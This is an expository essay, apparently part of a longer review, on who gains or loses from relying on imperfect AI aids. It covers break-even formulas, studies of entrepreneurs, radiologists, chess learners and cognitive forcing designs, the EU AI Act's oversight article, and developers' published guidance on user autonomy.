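Counting mistakes instead of comparing rates can also make heavy users look worse at catching errors than light users when both are equally good at it. Suppose a chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and everyone catches 40% of its errors. Someone who asks it 1,000 questions a year will accept 30 wrong answers, while someone who asks 100 will accept three.

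Separating these explanations would take an experiment that randomly assigned some people to use AI daily for several months and others to go without. Researchers could then give everyone the same set of answers, some wrong, and compare how many errors each group caught. The result would help show whether heavy users should cut back. If regular use makes them careless, using AI less should make them better at catching its errors. If they use AI because they already had trouble paying attention, taking it away would remove help without fixing that trouble.

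## Do weaker performers end up better or worse off?

People who catch few of an AI's errors may still be better off using it. They tend to lose more than others when the AI is wrong, but they can also gain more when it is right, and a good AI is right far more often than wrong.

### When an imperfect aid helps on average

Let u be a person's accuracy without the aid, a their accuracy when the aid is right, and b their accuracy when it is wrong. If the aid is right in a share r of cases, the person's average accuracy with it is r × a + (1 − r) × b. This is higher than u when

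r > (u − b) / (a − b)

The fraction is what the person loses when the aid is wrong, divided by the difference between their accuracy with good advice and with bad.

In Shaw and Nave's first experiment with puzzles, the chatbot had to be right a little over a third of the time for people to score as well with it as without it (37.5%, using rounded accuracies of 0.46 without the chatbot, 0.71 when it was right and 0.31 when it was wrong). It was right about half the time, well above that threshold.

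The table compares two invented users.

| | Weaker user | Stronger user |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the aid | 30% | 70% |
| Accuracy when the aid is right | 70% | 85% |
| Accuracy when the aid is wrong | 10% | 60% |
| Reliability at which the aid breaks even | 33% | 40% |
| Average accuracy if the aid is right 35% of the time | 31% | 69% |
| Average accuracy if the aid is right 95% of the time | 67% | 84% |

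The weaker user loses 20 percentage points when the aid is wrong, compared with 10 for the stronger user, but gains 40 points when it is right, compared with 15. The weaker user can therefore break even with a less accurate aid than the stronger user needs. An aid that is right 95% of the time cuts the gap between them from 40 points to 17.

Other numbers would give the opposite result. If the weaker user reached only 40% accuracy with correct advice, perhaps because they did not know how to apply it, they would need an aid that was right two-thirds of the time. So we need to measure all three accuracies before we can use the formula to tell who gains more.

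Many studies leave out how accurate people are without the AI, including the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which beginners caught far fewer wrong suggestions than veterans. If each group responded to suggestions as it did in that experiment, but with an AI that was right 90% of the time, beginners would rate about 74% of mammograms correctly and veterans about 79%. Beginners would therefore do better with the AI if they rated fewer than about 74% correctly on their own.

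The formula also treats b as fixed, although people check a reliable aid less. In the worst case, b falls to zero and the threshold becomes u / a, which is 43% for the weaker user and 82% for the stronger one, who has many more correct answers to lose by no longer checking.

### What the average hides

Averages count every mistake equally. Suppose the weaker user asks 100 questions about medicines, and the aid answers 95 of them correctly. Compared with working alone, she gets about 38 more questions right when the aid is right and one more wrong when it is wrong. She is better off with the aid unless the extra mistake is more than about 38 times as serious as the average mistake it prevents. That could happen if most of the prevented mistakes are about whether to take a tablet with food, but the extra one is missing a dangerous interaction.

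The user could also make dangerous mistakes on her own, so severe errors count against the aid only if the mistakes it causes are worse than the ones it prevents. They might be worse because a person who would have asked a pharmacist when unsure may not ask after getting a confident wrong answer.

The formula also uses today's value of u, but a person's unaided skill can fall through lack of practice, or fail to grow. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the weaker user scores 67%. If she is a trainee who would have reached 75% after a year of practising alone, the aid eventually leaves her worse off, even though a comparison on her first day would have shown a large benefit. If her accuracy would have stayed near 30% however much she practised, she loses nothing in this way.

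### Customer support, writing and mammograms

The best-known early experiments with generative AI found that weaker performers gained most. In 2023, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond reported this for customer-support workers, and Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang for people doing business writing. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) describes these and similar experiments, in which AI helped people write better text more quickly. The largest average improvements were about 0.4 standard deviations, enough to move an average worker ahead of roughly 65% of their peers.

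The same pattern appeared before chatbots in a 2020 study of health insurance brokers by Jonathan Gruber and colleagues, where AI decision support improved retirees' choices by $278 on average and narrowed the differences between brokers.

In these tasks, a weak performer could use the AI's output almost unchanged. A support worker can send a suggested reply as it stands, so its quality depends little on who sends it. In the formula, a is then high for everyone, so people with a low u gain most.

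Later evidence is less consistent. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest* mentions evidence that the most experienced developers at Google benefit most from AI coding tools. It also reports that established authors have used AI to publish more, while newcomers using it have flooded the market with poor books. Models are also much stronger now than in 2023, which should raise accuracy for everyone, but it is unclear who gains most.

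An older study of mammography suggests that an aid can help most people slightly while harming the best performers by a larger amount. Fifty professionals had read 180 mammograms with and without computer-aided detection, software that marks suspicious areas. The original analysis found no significant effect on average. Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the data to see whether the software had helped some readers and hindered others.

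For the 44 readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy tissue, the software raised the share of relatively easy cancers they found by 1.6 percentage points. There were 45 of these cancers, and the software had marked most of them. For the six best readers, it lowered the share of 15 relatively difficult cancers they found by 14.5 points (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 25.7). On average, each of the 44 readers found less than one extra cancer, and each of the six missed about two more.

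This makes sense because the software can only make readers miss cancers they would otherwise have found, and the best readers would have found more of the difficult ones. But the analysis was exploratory, and six readers is a very small group. The two results also concern different cancers, so they don't show that the other readers escaped harm on the difficult ones. Those other readers were 44 of the 50, which is too much of the sample to treat as a group of weak performers.

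### Small businesses in Kenya

The strongest evidence that AI can harm weaker performers comes from a 2023 trial in Kenya by Otis and colleagues. They recruited 640 owners of small businesses, such as food stalls, poultry farms and shops offering computer access and printing. The typical owner was 26 and had been in business for a year. Half could message an assistant based on GPT-4 on WhatsApp as often as they liked. The rest received links to standard business training guides, which hardly anyone seems to have used.

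The researchers instructed the assistant to answer each question with three to five practical suggestions suited to a Kenyan business with little money. They warned owners that its advice could be wrong or unhelpful, and encouraged them to think carefully about which suggestions to follow. For about two months, they surveyed the owners about their revenues and profits.

On average, the assistant made no significant difference. The researchers had planned in advance to compare owners whose businesses were doing better or worse than the median before the trial. According to the published version, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the assistant lowered the weaker half's revenues and profits by nearly 10%, while the stronger half may have gained more than 15%.

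The loss among weaker businesses is better established than the gain among stronger ones. The loss and the difference between the two halves both remained statistically significant after Otis and colleagues corrected for running several tests. The gain fell just short of significance.

Owners in the two halves asked similar numbers of questions on similar topics and received similar advice. A computer model trained to identify an owner's half from their messages did no better than guessing. So Otis and colleagues looked at what owners said they had changed in their businesses.

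| Share of owners whose descriptions mentioned | Weaker half, no AI | Weaker half, with AI | Stronger half, no AI | Stronger half, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI assistant | 1% | 2% | 1% | 11% |
| Discounts or advertising | 41% | 53% | 55% | 50% |

The researchers conclude that weaker owners picked generic advice, such as cutting prices and advertising, which cost them money without bringing in enough new business. Stronger owners picked suggestions that suited their circumstances. One began renting out gaming accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a way to get power during blackouts.

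If this is right, weaker owners made commission errors. Those errors also count as over-reliance, because similar owners without the assistant did better using their own judgement.

The second row of the table makes the explanation less convincing, though. With the assistant, the weaker half mentioned discounts or advertising about as often as the stronger half did without it. Discounts and advertising can't be bad ideas for every business, so the harm would have to come from using them in the wrong place or carrying them out badly. A shop with thin margins may not survive a price cut that a busier shop can afford. The researchers also did not assign particular suggestions at random, so they could not test whether discounts and advertising caused the losses.

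Otis and colleagues also changed their explanation. In the February 2024 version, they concluded that weaker owners did worse because they asked for help with harder tasks, but in later versions they found no meaningful difference between what the weaker and stronger halves asked. The evidence that the assistant harmed weaker businesses is therefore considerably stronger than the evidence about why.

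"Weaker" here also means lower revenues and profits, which may reflect a poor location or a lack of savings as much as poor judgement. These owners might choose the same advice as others but be less able to carry it out. A bad month would also hurt them more, because some owners in the trial earned only about $15 a month in profit.

The trial still matters because it measured people's livelihoods, whereas most experiments measure answers to test questions. It also shows a limit of the formula, which assumes that an aid is equally reliable for everyone. Advice to cut prices may be right for one shop and wrong for the next, so the same aid can be much more reliable for one owner than for another.

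### A statistical trap

The evidence on chest X-rays was also unclear for some time, even though they have fairly definite answers, unlike questions about running a shop. Feiyang Yu and colleagues (2024) analysed 140 of the radiologists from the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, in which participants gave an AI's estimates too little weight. The AI helped some radiologists and harmed others, but those who did worse without it did not consistently gain more from it. Years of experience did not predict who would benefit either. Radiologists who outperformed their colleagues without the AI generally still did so with it.

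Yu and colleagues also showed how easily regression to the mean could lead a researcher to a different, mistaken conclusion. A radiologist who happens to read one X-ray badly while working alone will look weak. Their next reading of the same X-ray, with AI, will probably be better simply because such bad luck is unlikely to happen twice. Across many radiologists, those who looked weak will then seem to gain most from the AI even if it has no effect.

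To avoid this problem, Yu and colleagues measured each radiologist's skill on one set of patients and the AI's benefit on another. When they deliberately used the same patients for both, they found a strong link between lower skill and greater benefit. With separate patients, the link was no longer statistically significant.

Regression to the mean does not explain the Kenyan result, because a random half of the weaker owners had no assistant, and their luck should have changed in the same way. But regression is a good reason to distrust a simple before-and-after comparison that finds large gains among a company's weakest staff.

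### Knowing how good one's judgement is

Performance without AI may predict the benefit poorly because using advice well also requires people to know how good their own judgement is. Someone is well calibrated if they are right about 90% of the time when they say they are 90% sure. A weak performer can be well calibrated even when a stronger one is far too confident.

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, tried to separate the two traits. They asked 732 people to estimate, for 160 photographs of faces, the probability that each person was over 21. About two-thirds of the participants saw an AI's estimate for half of the photographs. The researchers told them the AI was better than the average person but worse than the best. It was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone.

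The researchers measured skill and calibration on one set of photographs and the benefit of AI on another, which avoids regression to the mean. They defined calibration as the gap between a person's average confidence and accuracy. For example, someone whose answers imply 80% confidence on average but who is right 65% of the time has a gap of 15 points.

Average accuracy without AI was 65.5%, and the AI raised it by about 7 points. The table shows the expected gains for people one standard deviation above or below average on each trait, calculated from the researchers' regression.

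| Gain in accuracy from AI | Well calibrated | Poorly calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate without AI | 9.7 points | 7.0 points |
| More accurate without AI | 5.4 points | 2.7 points |

People who were bad at the task and knew it gained the most from the AI, presumably because they were the most willing to defer to it. People who were good at the task but misjudged their ability gained the least. About 80% of people were overconfident. More confident people did relatively worse when the AI was right, and less confident people did relatively worse when it was wrong.

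AI also narrowed the gap in accuracy between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles, from 5.8 points to 3.9. Caplin and colleagues estimate that the gap would have fallen to 2.3 if everyone had been perfectly calibrated, because less accurate people also tended to be less well calibrated. They calculated this from the regression and did not train anyone, so the estimate assumes that people whose calibration improved would use AI as well as people who are already calibrated.

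Calibration seems to reconcile the conflicting studies only partly. It can explain why two equally weak performers get different benefits from the same AI. But it does not seem to explain the losses in Kenya by itself, because in the age-guessing task even weak performers with poor calibration gained 7 points, more than strong performers with good calibration did.

The difference between the tasks probably matters more. People guessing ages could copy an estimate that was more accurate than nearly anyone's, and they knew roughly how accurate it was. The Kenyan owners received an average of about two dozen suggestions each, weren't told which were good for their business, and had to carry out the ones they chose. Owners who know they are bad at running a shop have a reason to take advice, but knowing this doesn't help them much in choosing between a discount and a new product.

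### The same idea tested on radiologists

Daniel Martin, one of Caplin's co-authors, later looked for the same pattern among professionals in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026). He used the same radiology data as Yu and colleagues but included all 227 radiologists. He counted a reading as accurate if it agreed with five experts on whether a finding was present.

On this measure, accuracy rose only from 90.1% without AI to 90.6% with it. When Martin considered skill alone, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, but the result was just short of statistical significance. When he also considered calibration, the link between lower skill and larger gains became about twice as strong, and both skill and calibration were significantly related to the gain. The gain from AI was about 0.7 points larger for each standard deviation of lower accuracy and about 0.5 points larger for each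 standard deviation of better calibration.

Radiologists who are less accurate also tend to be less well calibrated. Their lower accuracy gives them more room to gain from AI assistance, but their misplaced confidence limits how much they gain. An analysis of skill alone can hide both effects because they partly cancel out.

According to Martin's estimates, a radiologist who was one standard deviation less accurate than average and one standard deviation better calibrated would gain about 1.7 points. One who was more accurate but less well calibrated would lose about 0.7 points. These differences are small, although one extra correct finding in every 60 could matter in a busy hospital.

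The evidence for calibration is also less secure than the evidence for skill. When Martin measured calibration within ten bands of confidence instead of overall, its link with the benefit of AI was no longer significant, while the link with skill still was. Among 140 radiologists selected to match the sample in Yu and colleagues' study, neither link was significant, though both were in the same direction. This doesn't contradict the main finding, because a smaller sample makes significant results less likely, but the finding does depend on the extra radiologists.

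Martin did not change anyone's calibration, so his results are associations. Well-calibrated radiologists may also be more careful, or better at judging when an AI estimate fits the image. His results agree with those of Caplin and colleagues, which is encouraging because the task and the people were so different. A test by a team with no connection to the original study would be stronger.

### Doing worse than the AI but better than before

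A much-cited meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 74 studies that compared people alone, AI alone, and people working with AI. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people alone outperformed the AI, but it tended to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

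But a weaker performer can do worse than the aid alone and still benefit greatly from it. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, the hypothetical weaker user scores 67%, compared with 30% unaided. Similarly, in the age-guessing experiment, about 68% of people with AI would have done better by following it every time, yet on average they did better than people without it.

The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital choosing between an AI alone and a doctor with an AI should care whether adding the doctor improves the results. But someone deciding whether to use a chatbot needs to know if they will do better with it than without it, and Vaccaro and colleagues' main result does not show this.

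*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) argues that the result is also too pessimistic because most of the studies gave people little chance to learn. A typical study lasted one session, with about 30 tasks, no practice and no feedback on which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback in any condition.

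Berger and colleagues reanalysed all 74 papers. Without feedback, people working with AI did about 0.17 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. With feedback, they did about 0.12 better, although neither figure was clearly different from zero. The gap was larger when the AI also explained its answers: people did 0.31 worse without feedback and 0.30 better with it. The last figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 24 of the 370 results.

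A plausible reason is that an explanation makes advice more convincing whether it is right or wrong, and feedback lets people find out which. Feedback could also improve calibration by showing people how often they are right themselves. But none of the 74 studies randomly assigned who got feedback. Studies that include feedback may use easier or more predictable tasks, which could explain the difference in results. The reanalysis also didn't compare weaker and stronger performers, so it can't show whether feedback helps the weakest most.

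Feedback can't explain all of the gains, because Caplin and colleagues gave their participants no feedback. Feedback may matter more when advice varies in quality and people have to choose which advice to follow. But a Kenyan shopkeeper whose takings fall after a price cut may not know whether the advice was to blame.

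## Can over-reliance be reduced without taking help from those who need it?

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides most attempts to reduce over-reliance into those that encourage people to weigh the evidence for themselves and those that help people understand the AI and how reliable it is. Nearly all of them require the user to do something extra, such as reading an explanation or answering a question before seeing the AI's answer. This is a small task for many people, but for someone who uses an aid because they have little attention to spare, the extra work may do more harm than the errors it prevents.

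### Warnings and practice with failures

Telling people that an aid can be wrong burdens them very little, but it also seems to achieve little. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey compared a warning with first-hand experience of an aid's failures. Twenty-three engineering students ran a simulated spacecraft life-support system. The aid raised an alarm when something broke, diagnosed the fault and recommended repairs. The students could check it by calling up tank levels and flow rates, one click at a time.

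The experimenters told all the students that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. In the test that followed, it handled nine faults correctly and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had received only the warning, 80% failed to notice in time, compared with 18% of those who had seen the aid miss faults before. When the aid missed another fault later in the test, the figures were 22% for the warning-only group and 18% for the other.

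The students with only a warning therefore learned the same lesson one failure later. Practice with failures seems to work mainly by letting people have their first bad experience in training, where it does no damage. It also creates ongoing work. While the aid was silent, students who had seen it miss faults called up information about 19 times a minute, compared with 14 for the others. Someone who finds it hard to divide their attention might not be able to keep that up for long.

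The students also learned only a narrow lesson. When the aid misdiagnosed the last fault, 74% of them followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Those with practice had seen the aid miss faults but had never seen it misdiagnose one. An earlier experiment by Manzey, Bahner and Hueper (2006) found the reverse. Students who met false diagnoses in training later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not watch the system more closely when the aid reported no fault.

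Training therefore has to include each kind of failure. That is feasible for an aid with two functions and much harder for a chatbot, which can be wrong about almost anything. More checking would also not prevent some errors, since a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had looked at every reading they needed to refute it.

The experiment had about a dozen students in each group, so it could have missed a moderate effect on commission errors. But its results fit the 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. Training and instructions can evidently reduce it somewhat. Twenty hours of training did not fully protect the Pakistani doctors, although warning cues shown alongside the advice raised doctors' scores in the later trial.

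Nobody has to remember a cue that appears at the moment of decision, but people stop reading warnings they see all day. *Who Does What?*, a study of the roles people give to language models, mentions "alert fatigue" among physicians as one way that measures meant to make people think can backfire.

### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring, to design them so that human overseers can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. The design must also let overseers interpret the output, disregard it and stop the system.

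The EU adopted the Act in 2024 and set 2 August 2026 as the starting date for most of the high-risk rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing that date to December 2027 at the latest, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

The spacecraft experiment suggests that awareness training will change little if employers reduce it to one slide in a course, because the less successful group had received just such a warning. Romeo and Conti, citing a 2024 paper by Ruschemeier and Hondrich, say that neither the AI Act nor the EU's data protection law deals adequately with automation bias. A regulator could learn more by testing how many planted errors overseers catch than by checking what they have been told. The Act's article also covers only high-risk systems, so it doesn't protect someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about ibuprofen.

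### Explanations

Explanations often make an AI more convincing instead of revealing its bad reasoning. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which explanations alone did not reduce over-reliance and sometimes increased it. Romeo and Conti add that explanations can reinforce misplaced trust if they are too technical or too simple, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI, the people who most need to catch its errors.

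Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, suspected that the explanations in earlier experiments had been too much work to check. If an AI estimates the calories in a meal and lists the calories in each ingredient as its explanation, checking the list is about as hard as estimating the total, so people have little reason to check it. An explanation should help only if checking it takes much less effort than doing the task.

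In five studies, 731 people had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. In easy mazes, people who saw an explanation followed wrong answers as often as people who saw only the answer. In harder mazes, where working alone took more effort, the explanation reduced over-reliance. It helped more when it was easier to follow. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them more money.

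These results support the view that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit, even if unconsciously. They also suggest that people who over-rely can be helped, because the same sort of person checks more when checking is easier. But a patient who reads a chatbot's reasons for a diagnosis, however clearly written, can't test them the way anyone can test a route through a maze, by tracing it to see whether a wall blocks it.

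### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people stop and think before they accept an answer. The idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists serve this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three of them on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate, and chose a lower-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons.

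The ordinary designs showed the suggestion immediately, and one included a note when the AI was unsure. The forcing designs required people to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or give their own answer first. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
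| Meals where the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs recovered almost half of the performance people lost to wrong suggestions. They made no difference to performance across all the meals, so people must have gained a little less from the AI when it was right. Such designs are therefore useful where following a wrong answer does more harm than missing a right one. None of the three designs was significantly better than the others.

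Buçinca and colleagues also worried that forcing might widen gaps between people. They split participants at the median by need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, and concluded that the higher group benefited more. Their results support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who picked the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the higher group and from 9% to 26% in the lower group. The groups differed more on the full task, which also required picking the best replacement. The higher group rose from 2% to 11% and the lower group from 3% to 6%, though the lower group's gain could be chance. So few people got the full task right that it is hard to tell whether the higher group benefited more.

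Participants found the forcing designs more complex on the whole. Surprisingly, the people who enjoy thinking trusted these designs less and were less keen to use them again, while the others' ratings hardly changed. If forcing had exhausted people who avoid mental effort, we would expect them to have rated the designs lower.

In another trial, reported in *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 people made decisions about the risk of violence in psychiatry. Three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from an AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. However, Raees and Papangelis count forcing among the measures that improved appropriate reliance in the studies they reviewed. Several other measures in those studies made no difference or did harm.

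Need for cognition measures how much people like to think hard, so it is an imperfect guide to who is harmed by cognitive forcing. A woman with ADHD may enjoy difficult arguments and still lose her place when a program makes her wait 30 seconds.

### Help timed by the system

Forcing designs delay an answer but still provide it. A stricter approach is to have the system control when it helps and how much it reveals. Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani tested this for 12 weeks with more than 200 chess club members, and Poulidis describes the results in INSEAD Knowledge's *How On‑Demand AI Assistance Undermines Learning*.

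Everyone played training games against a chess engine set to their level. At important moments, the program alerted them that the position contained a best move but didn't show it. After they moved, the program either confirmed that they had found it or showed what they had missed, according to the project's website, *AI-Enabled Chess Training*. One randomly chosen group could also press a button at any time to reveal the best move.

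Students with the button played better during training games but learned less. After 12 weeks, their performance without help had improved by 30%, compared with 64% for students who had only the alerts. Students with the button pressed it about five times per game in the first week and 11 times by the last. The performance gap remained in tests weeks later, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning*.

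Knowing the risk evidently did not stop these students from over-relying on help. They told the researchers that too much help would hurt their learning, and many said that it spoiled their sense of achievement. Glessmer (2026), in *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025)*, notes that 40% of the group with the button chose to have no tips at all when asked what kind of training they would prefer in future.

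Part of the reason may be that students with the button played 24% fewer training games. If learning were proportional to the number of games, that would have cut a 64% gain to about 49%, so most of the gap must have another cause. The harm came mainly from asking for help with positions that were difficult but within the student's ability, while asking about very easy or very hard positions made little difference.

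The experiment can't show that timing made the difference, because the button also gave a different kind of help. It showed students which move to play before they had tried to find one, whereas the alerts only marked positions that needed thought. The researchers would have needed another group to separate these effects. That group could have had a button that only pointed out important positions, or a program that sometimes revealed the best move in advance without being asked.

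This also explains an apparent conflict with the meal experiment, where making people click for the AI's suggestion was one of the measures that reduced over-reliance. The click made help harder to get in that experiment, because the answer otherwise always appeared. In the chess program, people who didn't click got no answer until after their move, so clicking gave them help sooner.

In ordinary play, too, people seem to make poor choices about when to get help. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, studied 52,000 people on an online chess platform. Players were far more likely to ask for AI feedback after doing well than after doing badly. Feedback on successes lowered their later performance, while feedback on failures raised it. Stronger players asked for feedback more often. But the players chose when to ask, so other differences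 between them may explain part of the pattern.

In the 12-week experiment, skill did not protect students from the harm of having the help button. Students who had spent more time on chess beforehand lost less improvement than others, but they still lost some. Glessmer points out that even the students with the button improved more than club members who had not taken part. Those who signed up may have been keener to begin with, but there is no sign that unrestricted help was worse than having no program.

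Hamsa Bastani proposes making learners wait perhaps 30 seconds for a hint, or limiting how many hints they can request. This is sensible for people who want to get better at chess, but it offers little to someone who just wants to finish a form, because the wait only delays them.

### What extra effort costs

The participants in these trials were mostly students, online workers and chess players, so any harm the same measures would do to someone with ADHD or a failing memory has to be inferred. The inference is fairly strong, because *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* warns that too much disruption can add to people's mental load and make them perform worse, and people with less capacity reach that point sooner.

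Users may also give up on the aid. The invented user gets 30% of questions right alone and 67% with an aid that is right 95% of the time. If a forced check raises her accuracy on the aid's wrong answers from 10% to 40%, her average rises by just 1.5 points, because the aid is wrong on only one question in 20. If the check annoys her so much that she stops using the aid, she loses 37 points. The check would do more harm than good if more than about 4% of users like her gave up. That threshold would be higher if the aid's errors were much worse than her own, as they might be with drug doses.

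The same conflict can be measured in minutes for the calendar assistant that gets two entries in 100 wrong. Compulsory checking doubles the time lost for the person who needs three minutes to check an entry and catches only half of the errors. The result is very different if the assistant shows the relevant sentence of the email beside each new entry, which cuts each check to half a minute.

| 100 entries, two of them wrong | Minutes spent checking | Errors that get through | Total minutes lost |
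|---|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0 | 2 | 200 |
| Compulsory check, email not shown | 300 | 1 | 400 |
| Email sentence shown, catches 50% | 50 | 1 | 150 |
| Email sentence shown, catches 80% | 50 | 0.4 | 90 |

With the sentence in view, checking is worthwhile even if the person is no better at spotting errors. If seeing it also helps them notice that "Tuesday" and "Thursday" differ, they do better still. The numbers are made up, but the same logic explains the maze results. A forcing design makes people put in the effort of checking, whereas a better display reduces that effort, most of all for the people who needed the most effort to check.

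### Making checks cheaper

Links to sources are the most familiar way to make a chatbot's answers easier to check. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026) summarises a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people trust right and wrong answers alike, while clickable sources encouraged them to accept correct answers and discouraged them from accepting incorrect ones. But chatbots sometimes invent references, and even a real source can be hard to check. A link to the sentence about ibuprofen in a leaflet takes seconds to check, but a link to a 40-page document may be no help to someone who loses track halfway down a page.

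Chatbots can also flag which answers need checking. In another study by Kim and colleagues, people were less likely to accept wrong answers that included an expression of doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but", though the effect depended on the wording. These warnings should suit people with limited attention, who can save their effort for the doubtful answers. But the warnings need to appear on the answers most likely to be wrong, and wrong answers that sounded certain would make over-reliance worse.

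Partial answers, which are meant to keep people thinking, may be less useful than complete ones for catching errors. In an experiment described in *AI Watchdog*, people relied less on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution, and less still when they saw all of it. A full solution probably gives people more to test. So hints may be the better choice for a student learning algebra, and a full solution for someone who needs to know whether the answer is right. *AI Watchdog* also reports that people found an AI's data analysis easier to verify and correct when it came as a series of smaller goals and assumptions they could edit. A list of short steps may suit someone who can't hold a long argument in mind.

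Some measures try to change people's attitude without interrupting them. Welzel and Vincent built a writing program that shows people, as they write, how closely their text resembles the AI's suggestions. In a trial with four users, it seemed to make them more aware of what they had borrowed. The trial was too small to support a stronger conclusion, and, as with the chess students, awareness may not change behaviour. *Framing an AI with Values* reports that presenting an AI as having values made people rely on it less in writing. This is an improvement only if the help was bad, so people who write poorly without it could be worse off.

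A designer can also ask users to check only the decisions that matter. If five of the 100 calendar entries are hospital appointments, the slow checker can confirm just those in 15 minutes instead of spending 300 on all of them. The blind man's app might describe a greeting card without asking him to verify it, but tell him to confirm the dose of a dangerous drug with the pharmacist.

### Support that stays and support that fades

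Teachers often give a beginner plenty of help and withdraw it as the beginner improves. In principle, an AI tool could also reduce its help gradually, or offer help for only a few weeks. Much conventional support for people with ADHD is already temporary, since a course of therapy or social-skills training ends and the person then has to manage alone.

The weakness of this approach, according to *Understood* (Zhang, Li and Li, 2025), is that people who practise conversation in role-play often fail to carry the skill over to spontaneous conversations. Cognitive behavioural therapy can help, but it requires people to monitor their own thoughts as they go, which many adults with ADHD find difficult. If a person does not keep what they learned, taking the support away on schedule leaves them where they started.

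Zhang and colleagues built a system that helps people with ADHD during conversations. They first interviewed four clinicians and 12 adults with ADHD, who described trouble with working memory, pauses and sudden changes of topic. The user wears a headset that displays a running summary of the conversation and a reminder if they go off topic. It suggests the next words only when the user gets stuck and asks for help. In a laboratory comparison, people with ADHD spoke more fluently with the system than without it.

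The word suggestions give users the same kind of control that held back the chess students, but the two groups want different things from the help. A chess student comes to practise and misses that practice by pressing the button. A man who asks for a word wants to finish his story, and the suggestion lets him do that. After a year with the headset, he might be less fluent without it, which a short laboratory study could not show. Whether that matters to him depends on how often he expects to be without the headset.

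Gradually withdrawing help makes most sense when a person's ability can still grow. A 14-year-old who relies on a chatbot to break an essay into steps might need fewer steps each term. For a person with dementia, a time limit would remove help as they came to need it more. Many people fall between these cases. A tool could test how much help they need by occasionally skipping a reminder for something unimportant and restoring it if they forget. It would have to tell them first, because a reminder that stops without warning is the failure that people who trust reminders are worst at noticing.

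### How developers want their assistants to behave

Chatbot developers have to decide how much help to give without knowing who is asking. Two of them have published documents about how their models should behave, and both give a lot of weight to the user's own choices.

In *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic asks its model, Claude, to treat users as "intelligent adults who are capable of determining what is good for them". It also defines helpfulness as more than doing what people ask, and includes care for their "deep interests and intentions". These two aims can conflict when someone asks for an answer they would learn more from working out themselves.

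The document's test for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, in which case Claude can just write it. That changes if the person has said they want to improve, or if there is good reason to think depending on Claude is against their long-term interest. By this test, Otto's use of his notebook was the right kind of reliance, but the chess students' use of the button was the wrong kind, since many of them disapproved of it.

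The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* describes the assistant as a tool to empower people and aims to "maximize users' autonomy" as far as is safe and feasible. It also tells the assistant not to encourage isolation or emotional reliance on itself. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it values users' autonomy over training models to follow its own view of what is good for society. This gives an assistant less room than Anthropic's test does to decide that a person relies on it too much.

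Both documents state intentions, and Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may not always match them. Anthropic's test is also hard to apply, because the message "fix this function" looks the same whether it comes from a student who will regret asking or a shopkeeper who wants a working website.

The companies' learning modes avoid this guesswork by letting users say what they want. OpenAI's study mode for ChatGPT and Anthropic's learning mode for Claude, both introduced in 2025, ask questions and offer hints before giving a full answer. But a ChatGPT user can turn study mode off mid-conversation and get the full answer, much like the chess students with the button. The restricted tutor in the Turkish school, which avoided the ordinary chatbot's harm, did not give students that option.

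### Protecting abilities or withholding help

Should an assistant protect people's abilities even when they have not asked it to? In *Always Want to Use it for Everything*, Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) argue that preventing lasting harm to young adults' development is paramount, which supports giving this group more protection. They collected accounts from 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. Participants described losing abilities through dependence on AI and feeling inadequate as a result.

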